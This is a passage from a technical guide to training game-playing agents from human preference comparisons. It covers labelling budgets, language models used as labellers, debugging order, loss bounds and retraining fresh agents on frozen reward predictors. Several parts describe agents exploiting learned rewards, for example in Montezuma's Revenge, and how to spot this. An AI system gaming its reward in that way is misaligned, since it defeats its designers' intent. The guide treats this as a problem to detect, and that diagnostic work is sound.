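These results also suggest that selecting uncertain pairs could be a problem. If people and the predictor find the same pairs difficult, the labeller gets more questions that they are likely to answer wrongly. B-Pref's comparison of selection methods and the UBP2 tests couldn't show this problem, because their labellers made no such mistakes. Li and colleagues leave studies with people to future work, so we don't know how often human mistakes follow these patterns.

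### Letting a language model answer

A language model could replace the human labeller. Li and colleagues tested this with three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes images as well as text. In CartPole, the smallest was wrong 46% of the time, the middle one 7% and the largest 0.8%. In a harder task, where a robot arm pushes a ball into a goal, the error rates were 46%, 36% and 30%, and no agent learned the task.

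The CartPole agent trained on the smallest model's labels learned surprisingly well, even though almost half the labels were wrong. It scored about −200, where closer to zero is better, while an agent trained with the same proportion of random mistakes scored about −2,200. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of similar images, so the predictor could still learn that an upright pole is better than a fallen one. The middle model's agent did worse than its random-mistake equivalent, scoring −158 against −22. The two larger models had only one run each, so their scores are weak evidence.

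In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2025), Tu, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini written descriptions of a robot arm's movements instead of images. When the arm had to press a button, the model's choices matched the task's own score on only 58% of pairs. Early pairs often showed two failed attempts, which a person would also find hard to rank.

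The program asked each question twice, with the clips in the opposite order the second time, and discarded the pair if the answers conflicted. This raised the accuracy to 65%. Discarding these pairs also worked better than storing them as ties. Similarly, a confused person should answer "can't tell" and not "tie".

Second, the model wrote an imagined movement that did the task better, and the program recorded it as preferred over a real clip. Accuracy then rose to 72%, though nothing had improved the model's judgment. The extra data improved the agent, and the better agent produced clips that were easier to compare. Inventing clips works when a clip is a list of coordinates, but in Pong the model would have to produce a convincing sequence of screen images.

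Tu and colleagues report success rates on several robot-arm tasks that are similar to or better than those from synthetic answers based on the true score. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes than the ones in either study.

Both studies measured accuracy against a known score, and neither had people compare the same clips, so they don't show that a model can replace a human labeller. In CartPole, a program can judge the pole's angle without an AI model, so replacing the labeller there saves little. Replacing a person is harder when the preference has no formula, as with how closely a car should keep level with the traffic.

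Before using a model to compare clips, a builder can answer 100 pairs by hand and count how often the model gives the same answer whichever clip comes first. If it agrees on 90 of them, the standard error is three percentage points. The disagreements are worth examining closely, because a model that consistently rewards the wrong thing can do more harm than one that makes occasional mistakes.

### A plan for one person with 1,500 comparisons

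The Pong schedule from the previous section fits a budget of 1,500 comparisons, with up to 500 before training, 750 during it and 250 in reserve. The agent trains for 20 million steps, with a session of about 40 comparisons after every million steps.

| Stage | Comparisons | 3 to 5 seconds each | 750 an hour | 500 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial batch | 500 | 25 to 42 min | 40 min | 1 h |
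| 19 sessions | 750 | 38 to 63 min | 1 h | 1 h 30 min |
| Reserve | 250 | 13 to 21 min | 20 min | 30 min |
| Total | 1,500 | 1 h 15 min to 2 h 5 min | 2 h | 3 h |

Each session takes two to five minutes, but the labeller has to be there for 19 of them. At the speed of Rahtz's machine, a million steps take about 39 minutes and the whole run takes 13 hours. The easiest solution is to make the program wait for the labeller, so that the run can stretch over two or three days. Nine sessions of about 83 comparisons, two million steps apart, would take the same labelling time with about half the interruptions, but the agent would have longer to go wrong between checks.

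Before anyone labels clips, the builder should rehearse the whole plan with a synthetic labeller that reads Pong's score and gets 10% of its answers wrong. The rehearsal takes only computer time, and if the agent can't learn from 1,500 of these answers, it probably won't learn from 1,500 human ones either.

If the labeller can stop the initial batch early, for example at 300 comparisons, the other 200 go into the reserve. In later sessions, the program should draw random pairs of clips from play since the previous session.

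By the ratio from the 2017 study, 1,500 human answers are about as useful as 900 synthetic ones, which is slightly below the smallest budget that Ibarz and colleagues tested. That makes the plan a reasonable first attempt for a game as easy as Pong. But their human runs used at least 3,400 comparisons, so 1,500 may not be enough to produce an agent that wins nearly every point. If the agent is still improving when the comparisons run out, another 500 would take the labeller between 25 minutes and an hour.

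For CartPole, 175 initial comparisons and two or three sessions of 50 take less than 40 minutes, even at Rahtz's speed. It makes sense to start with CartPole and use the larger budget once everything works.

### Which choices save the most labour

This ranking depends on both the size of each possible saving and the strength of the evidence for it, so a large but doubtful saving can rank below a smaller, almost certain one.

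| Rank | Choice | Labour it could save | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Save the comparisons and reuse them | 25 minutes to an hour for each new run that needs 500 initial comparisons | Strong for restarting failed runs; Rahtz cut an Enduro run from two and a half hours to half an hour |
| 2 | Record demonstrations in games that are hard to explore | About half | Fairly strong: nine games with three runs per setting, but mostly synthetic answers |
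| 3 | Rehearse with a synthetic labeller | All the labelling that a bug would have wasted | No direct measurement, but it costs no labelling |
| 4 | Let the agent explore first and reuse its stored play | Possibly most of it; a backflip took 50 comparisons instead of 900 | Moderate for robots, where several changes came together; weak for Atari |
| 5 | Select pairs by uncertainty | Unknown; the effect ranges from harmful to helpful | Conflicting, with the clear gains coming from error-free labellers |
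| 6 | Let a language model answer | Possibly nearly all | Weak for goals that have no score |
| 7 | Change how the comparisons spread over the run | Probably little | Ten runs per robot task found no big gain from shrinking or growing batches |

The saving in the first row applies mainly to the initial batch, because a new agent still needs fresh comparisons once it starts learning.

The order depends on the game. In Pong, demonstrations bring no significant gain and drop to last place. In Montezuma's Revenge, they come first because the agent makes no progress without them.

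## Checking a run and finding what went wrong

An agent that plays badly looks much the same whether the fault is in the game code, the learning algorithm, the reward predictor or the labels. The builder can find the fault by testing the parts one at a time, starting with runs that leave out most of the system.

### The order of tests

In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz recommends first checking how easily a standard algorithm can learn to play from the game's own score. He also advises against writing the reinforcement learning algorithm yourself, because you couldn't tell whether a failure came from the algorithm or from the system around it.

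Each test in the table adds something to the one before, so a failure probably comes from whatever is new.

| Test | What it adds | Where to look if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Moving dot, true score | The game and the learning algorithm | The game code, the algorithm's settings |
| Moving dot, synthetic labeller | Clips, the reward predictor, normalisation | The predictor's inputs, the way its rewards reach the agent |
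| Moving dot, person | The labelling page | Answers stored the wrong way round, clips that are hard to judge |
| Pong, true score | A harder game with rare rewards | The algorithm's settings, too little training |
| Pong, synthetic labeller | A harder reward to learn | The score mask, the number of comparisons |
| Pong, person | Human mistakes and priorities | The labels, the wording of the question |

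The dot game comes first because problems show up sooner. With synthetic comparisons, a dot run takes about an hour on a computer with a graphics card, while Rahtz's Pong run took 13 hours. But Rahtz warns that in a home-made game it is easy to write a reward that doesn't contain enough information to solve the task, or one that depends on the agent's current action. The reward predictor described earlier never receives the action, so it couldn't properly learn a reward that depends on it.

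If the agent learns from the true score but not with the synthetic labeller, the builder can do another run with the true score passed through the normalisation code that handles the predicted reward. If the agent now fails, the fault is in that code and not in the predictor.

The runs on the true score also provide a target, though not a strict upper limit. Ibarz and colleagues trained some agents with demonstrations and synthetic comparisons, and others with demonstrations and the true score. The agents with the learned reward scored much lower in Hero (35,000 against 106,000) and Breakout (85 against 310), but higher in Pong (19 against 11) and Private Eye (52,000 against 42,500).

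### Four causes of bad play

Ibarz and colleagues list four possible reasons for a low score. With a synthetic labeller that makes no mistakes, either the predictor hasn't fitted the comparisons or the agent isn't maximising the predicted reward. With a person, the labels may also contain mistakes, or the person may want something other than the score.

| Cause | What the builder would see | What to try |
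|---|---|---|
| The predictor doesn't fit | Accuracy near 50% on held-out answers; predicted rewards that make no sense when watched beside the game | Check the input images and the stored answers; see whether the predictor can memorise ten comparisons; then collect more |
| The agent doesn't maximise the predicted reward | Sensible predicted rewards whose average stays flat during training | Return to the true-score test; check the reward's scale; add exploration or demonstrations |
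| The labels are wrong | Synthetic answers work but human ones don't; the labeller answers the same pair differently on different days | Use larger video and shorter sessions; allow for random answers; relabel the worst batch |
| The labeller wants something else | Consistent answers that disagree with the score in a pattern; an agent that does what the labeller rewarded | Rewrite the question, or stop using the score as the measure of success |

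The table can help with AE Studio's Pong agent, which never learned to use the upper half of the screen. The builder could play a few rallies there by hand and look at the predicted rewards. If returning the ball earned a high reward, the agent would be failing to find that reward, and more exploration might help. If the reward was low or erratic, the predictor would need comparisons from that part of the screen.

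The builder can show the labeller 50 old pairs again, with the sides swapped, to distinguish mistakes from different priorities. If each answer is wrong with probability e, and the mistakes are independent, the two answers agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². That is 91% for a mistake rate of 5% and 82% for 10%, so about five to nine disagreements would be normal. A labeller who agrees with nearly all of their earlier answers but often contradicts the score probably wants something other than a higher score.

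Ibarz and colleagues separated these causes by adding mistakes to the synthetic answers. Mistakes at realistic rates did serious harm only in Montezuma's Revenge, which suggests that the labellers' priorities were the main problem in Pong and Breakout.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* tested its repair method in the tomato grid world with a less reliable synthetic labeller. A small drop in reliability had no effect, but performance fell when the labeller's accuracy on some pairs dropped from 90% to 75%.

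### Reading the predictor's loss

With 40% ties, as in the earlier example, the predictor's average loss can't fall below 0.28, and guessing gives 0.69. With the 10% allowance for random answers, the predictor can't give any answer a probability above 0.95. The loss on each clear preference is then at least −ln 0.95 = 0.05, which raises the lower bound on the average loss to 0.31.

Mistakes raise it further. If 5% of the clear preferences are wrong at random, the best possible average loss for a clear preference in new data is

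−0.05 ln 0.05 − 0.95 ln 0.95 = 0.20

and the bound with 40% ties is 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.40. With 10% mistakes it is 0.47. A held-out loss of 0.45 is therefore good for a human labeller, but would suggest a poor fit for a synthetic one that makes no mistakes. A training loss far below the bound means that the network is memorising the mistakes.

The share of ties changes during a run, so the program should recalculate the bound after every batch and plot it on the same graph as the loss. A gap between the loss and the bound doesn't always mean failure, as in Enduro.

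### Comparing predicted and true reward

The builder can let the finished agent play for 50,000 steps without further training and record the true and predicted rewards at every step. Summing each reward over blocks of 25 steps gives 2,000 points to plot, with the true reward on one axis and the predicted reward on the other. Blocks of 1,000 steps give another 50 points. The points should lie close to a rising straight line, but the two totals needn't be equal, because the scale and zero point of the predicted reward are arbitrary.

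Ibarz and colleagues made these plots for all nine games. In Enduro, the points fell close to a line with both human and synthetic answers, especially for totals over 1,000 steps. In Qbert, where the player changes the colour of tiles by hopping on them, the predictor trained on human answers didn't distinguish between changing one tile and changing two in a 25-step block. This mattered little, because its totals over 1,000 steps still matched the score well.

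A reward can disagree with the score over short blocks and still produce the right behaviour. Potential-based shaping, for example, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step, where Φ measures how promising a situation is, s is the current situation and s′ is the next. This doesn't change which behaviour is best. Without discounting (γ = 1), the additions over a block cancel except for Φ(last) − Φ(first), so they can weaken the match between predicted reward and score over 25 steps but make little difference over 1,000. A fixed reward for hitting the ball doesn't cancel. An agent that hits the ball 30 times in a rally collects it 30 times, so long blocks with few points scored can have a high predicted total.

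Even a good plot covers only one agent's play. In Montezuma's Revenge, the predictor trained on synthetic answers matched the score reasonably well, but a new agent trained on a frozen predictor learned to exploit it.

For tasks without a score, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well a reward's ranking of pairs agrees with a person's:

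coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P counts the pairs that have the same order under the person's ranking and the reward, and Q counts those that have opposite orders. X counts the pairs tied only under the reward, and Y counts those tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Suppose a person answers 100 new pairs, including 20 ties, and the predictor orders 64 of the other 80 correctly. The predictor almost never gives two clips exactly equal totals, so X is 0 and the coefficient is (64 − 16) / √(80 × 100) = 0.54. Because of the ties, even getting all 80 right would give only 0.89, so the coefficient is most useful for comparing two predictors on the same pairs. In a study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners picked a working reward function 41% more often when they had access to the coefficient, though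 they were choosing between hand-written rewards. The coefficient also can't detect errors in situations that no pair contains.

### Curves to watch during training

With on-policy methods such as A2C, Rahtz found policy entropy a much more sensitive sign of progress than reward per episode. Pong has six joystick moves, so an agent that chooses among them with equal probability has an entropy of ln 6 = 1.79. If the entropy stays there for hundreds of thousands of steps, the agent isn't learning anything from the reward. If it drops close to zero almost immediately, the agent has probably settled on one behaviour before trying others. A gradual fall is normal, but it also happens when the agent is learning the wrong behaviour.

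The clearest sign of reward hacking is that the predicted reward rises while the play gets worse. The builder has to watch whole episodes to see this, because a pointless rally can look like good play in a 1.7-second clip. Rahtz's program can play the agent's latest full episode in a second window while the labeller compares clips.

Predicted rewards from different stages of a run aren't directly comparable, because the program changes their zero point and scale each time it renormalises them. The builder can instead save an episode after every feedback interval and score all the saved episodes with the latest predictor. If a late episode has a higher predicted total than an early one but looks worse to the labeller, the current reward is wrong, and the labeller should compare clips of the new behaviour with clips of better behaviour.

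Fresh comparisons often correct a short dip in play, so it is not a reason to abandon a run. If play is still getting worse after two more batches of comparisons, it makes sense to pause the agent and look for the cause.

### Rahtz's eight months of debugging

After Rahtz finished his first version, none of his training runs succeeded. A couple of months later he traced the problem to the normalisation of rewards and pixel values. He had normalised the images used to train the policy but forgotten to normalise those used to train the reward predictor. The predictor's accuracy was fine throughout, so he had no obvious reason to suspect it.

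Accuracy depends only on which clip has the larger total predicted reward, so it can't reveal a reward that has the wrong scale or arrives at the wrong moment within a clip. Rahtz found the fault by asking why training in a simple test game worked much better when he gave the network the difference between successive frames. Subtracting one frame from the next sets the unchanging background to zero, which suggested a problem with normalisation.

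While tidying the code, he found that dropout was switching off different parts of the network for each clip in a pair. When he made dropout the same for both clips, the agent stopped learning, although the predictor's accuracy looked exactly the same. He doesn't explain why, but the mismatch may have added noise that kept the predictor from becoming overconfident.

Near the end of the project, Rahtz tried to repeat his successful run with the moving dot. He started three copies with the same settings, and only one learned the task. At that success rate, a single run after a bug fix is weak evidence of whether the fix worked. Even with nothing wrong in the code, three runs would all fail about 30% of the time and all succeed about 4% of the time.

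An average can also hide this kind of variation. If three Pong runs end with scores of 20, 19 and −21, their average is 6, which is not close to any of them. *Repairing Reward Functions* first used three runs per method and later added six more. In several settings the results varied too much for an ordinary average, so the paper left out the two best and two worst runs and averaged the middle five. A builder with only three runs should report all three scores.

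Repeated runs were a large part of the cost. Rahtz spent about $850 on computing, $650 of it on Google's Compute Engine and $200 on FloydHub, another cloud service. He also had free use of his university's machines. A Pong run took about ten hours on 16 processes and cost roughly $5 at 2018 prices, so testing one idea with three runs cost about $15. Getting even the simple test game to work took four times as many hours as writing the first version of the code.

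Because each run took so long, Rahtz learned to think more and experiment less. He kept a log of his hypotheses and what he wanted to learn from each run. Before starting a run, he imagined that it had failed, asked himself the most likely reason, and fixed that first. He also recommends recording every measurement that might be useful, including speed. He missed a multithreading bug for several months because he ignored a small, unexplained drop in frames per second.

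### Training a fresh agent on the finished predictor

The original agent can play well even if the final predictor hasn't learned the task. The agent learned from a long series of predictors, each correcting some of the faults of the one before. The final predictor only needs to keep an already skilled agent playing well, so it may not be able to train a new agent from random play.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this directly:

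1. They trained an agent and a reward predictor together in the usual way, with synthetic comparisons.
2. They froze the predictor.
3. They trained a new agent from random weights on the frozen predictor.
4. They compared the true scores of the original agent and the new one.

One of their tasks was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot must run forwards. Each run used 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, spread evenly over 50 rounds. Only the original agent's training time varied, from 1 million to 8 million steps, or 20,000 to 160,000 steps per round. For each training time, the team trained ten predictors and then five new agents on each predictor.

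Longer training gave the original agents higher true scores but the new agents lower ones. If the builder had looked only at the original agents, the longest runs would have seemed the best.

The compared clips may explain this. In an example run with 8 million steps, nearly all of them showed good running, while those from a run with 1 million steps covered bad, middling and good movement. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the predictor from the long run had too few examples of the transition from bad to good movement to guide an agent that is just starting to learn. This is another drawback of a long feedback interval, and it doesn't appear in the original agent's score.

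A second experiment tested whether averaging several predictors helps. The agent was meant to stay in one half of a 20-by-20 grid, divided by a wall with a narrow gap. The original agents spent most of their time in that half, so the comparisons contained little information about the other. With a single predictor, some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and scored close to zero. With an average of five predictors, every new agent did at least as well as its original. The original agents performed about the same with one predictor or five.

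A neural network can accidentally give very high rewards where it has no data, and a new agent may find those places. Averaging five predictors with independent errors of equal size reduces the typical error to 1/√5, or 45%, of its original size. This is a better argument for an ensemble than choosing clips by disagreement, but the evidence comes from one small grid world. In another grid world, which was 10 by 10, training the original agent for longer did no clear harm to new agents, so the HalfCheetah result doesn't apply everywhere.

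The problem can also occur without comparisons. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained a network directly on the true reward in a grid world. The network's output closely matched that reward in the original environment, but in a changed version it would have led an agent to an object that destroys the goal.

A later paper, *Repairing Reward Functions*, trained new agents on its repaired rewards in three simulations: traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose control. The new agents performed almost as well as possible in all three. With much longer training, the agents in the pandemic simulation improved, but those in the glucose simulation got worse. The paper therefore recommends training a new agent for the same number of steps as the agent used while learning the reward. The repaired rewards started from a hand-written formula, which may make them more reliable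 than rewards learned from comparisons alone.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) trained agents on fixed rewards learned from human judgements. They compared the standard cross-entropy loss with a new loss based on the alignment coefficient.

| Task | Standard loss | New loss | Default reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, landings on the pad | 50% | 70% | 100% |
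| Hopper, true score | 991 | 1,011 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo 7, lap time in seconds | 277.7 | 270.7 | 276.0 |

The LunarLander rewards came from 148 comparisons by one person. The Hopper rewards came from ratings that the researchers converted into an average of 5,700 pairs per person. Hopper is a one-legged robot that is supposed to hop forwards. In the standard version, it earns a reward of about 1,000 just for staying upright for a full episode, so the agents may have learned little more than not to fall over, despite the thousands of pairs.

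Results were better in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, but the predictor there had to learn only one number, how much to reward progress along the track, and the preferences came from lap times instead of human judgement. None of these tests had an original agent that trained alongside the predictor. They show that fixed rewards can be poor, but not how much it would have helped to keep collecting comparisons.

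One person working alone needs only computer time to run the fresh-agent test. The new agent should use the same algorithm, number of steps and reward normalisation as the original. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) also trains agents on a fixed predictor and normalises the rewards of its PPO agents.

If the new agent fails, the builder can keep the original one, since it plays well. But the builder shouldn't use the predictor to train another agent without fresh comparisons. The predicted rewards may also be more reliable if the builder adds clips of early and middling play to the predictor's data and averages several predictors.

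### A checklist for calling a run successful

1. An agent trained on the true score, where there is one, has learned the game with the same algorithm. The final agent's score is close to that agent's, or there is a known reason for the gap.
2. An agent trained on a constant reward does not learn the task, so the comparisons must have contributed.
3. Three runs with different random seeds have all worked, and the builder has written down each result separately.
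4. The predictor's held-out loss is well below 0.69 and reasonably close to the bound for the observed ties and mistakes.
5. Over blocks of 1,000 steps, predicted and true reward lie close to a rising line.
6. The labeller has watched at least ten complete episodes chosen at random and found no repeated trick that earns reward without doing the task.
7. If the task has no score, the labeller has compared 50 pairs of clips from the final agent and an earlier one without knowing which was which. The final agent should win at least 35, since chance alone would rarely produce that many.
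8. The play has stayed good for a full feedback interval after the last comparisons.
9. If the builder wants to reuse the predictor or claim that it has learned the goal, a fresh agent trained on it for the same number of steps plays about as well as the original.
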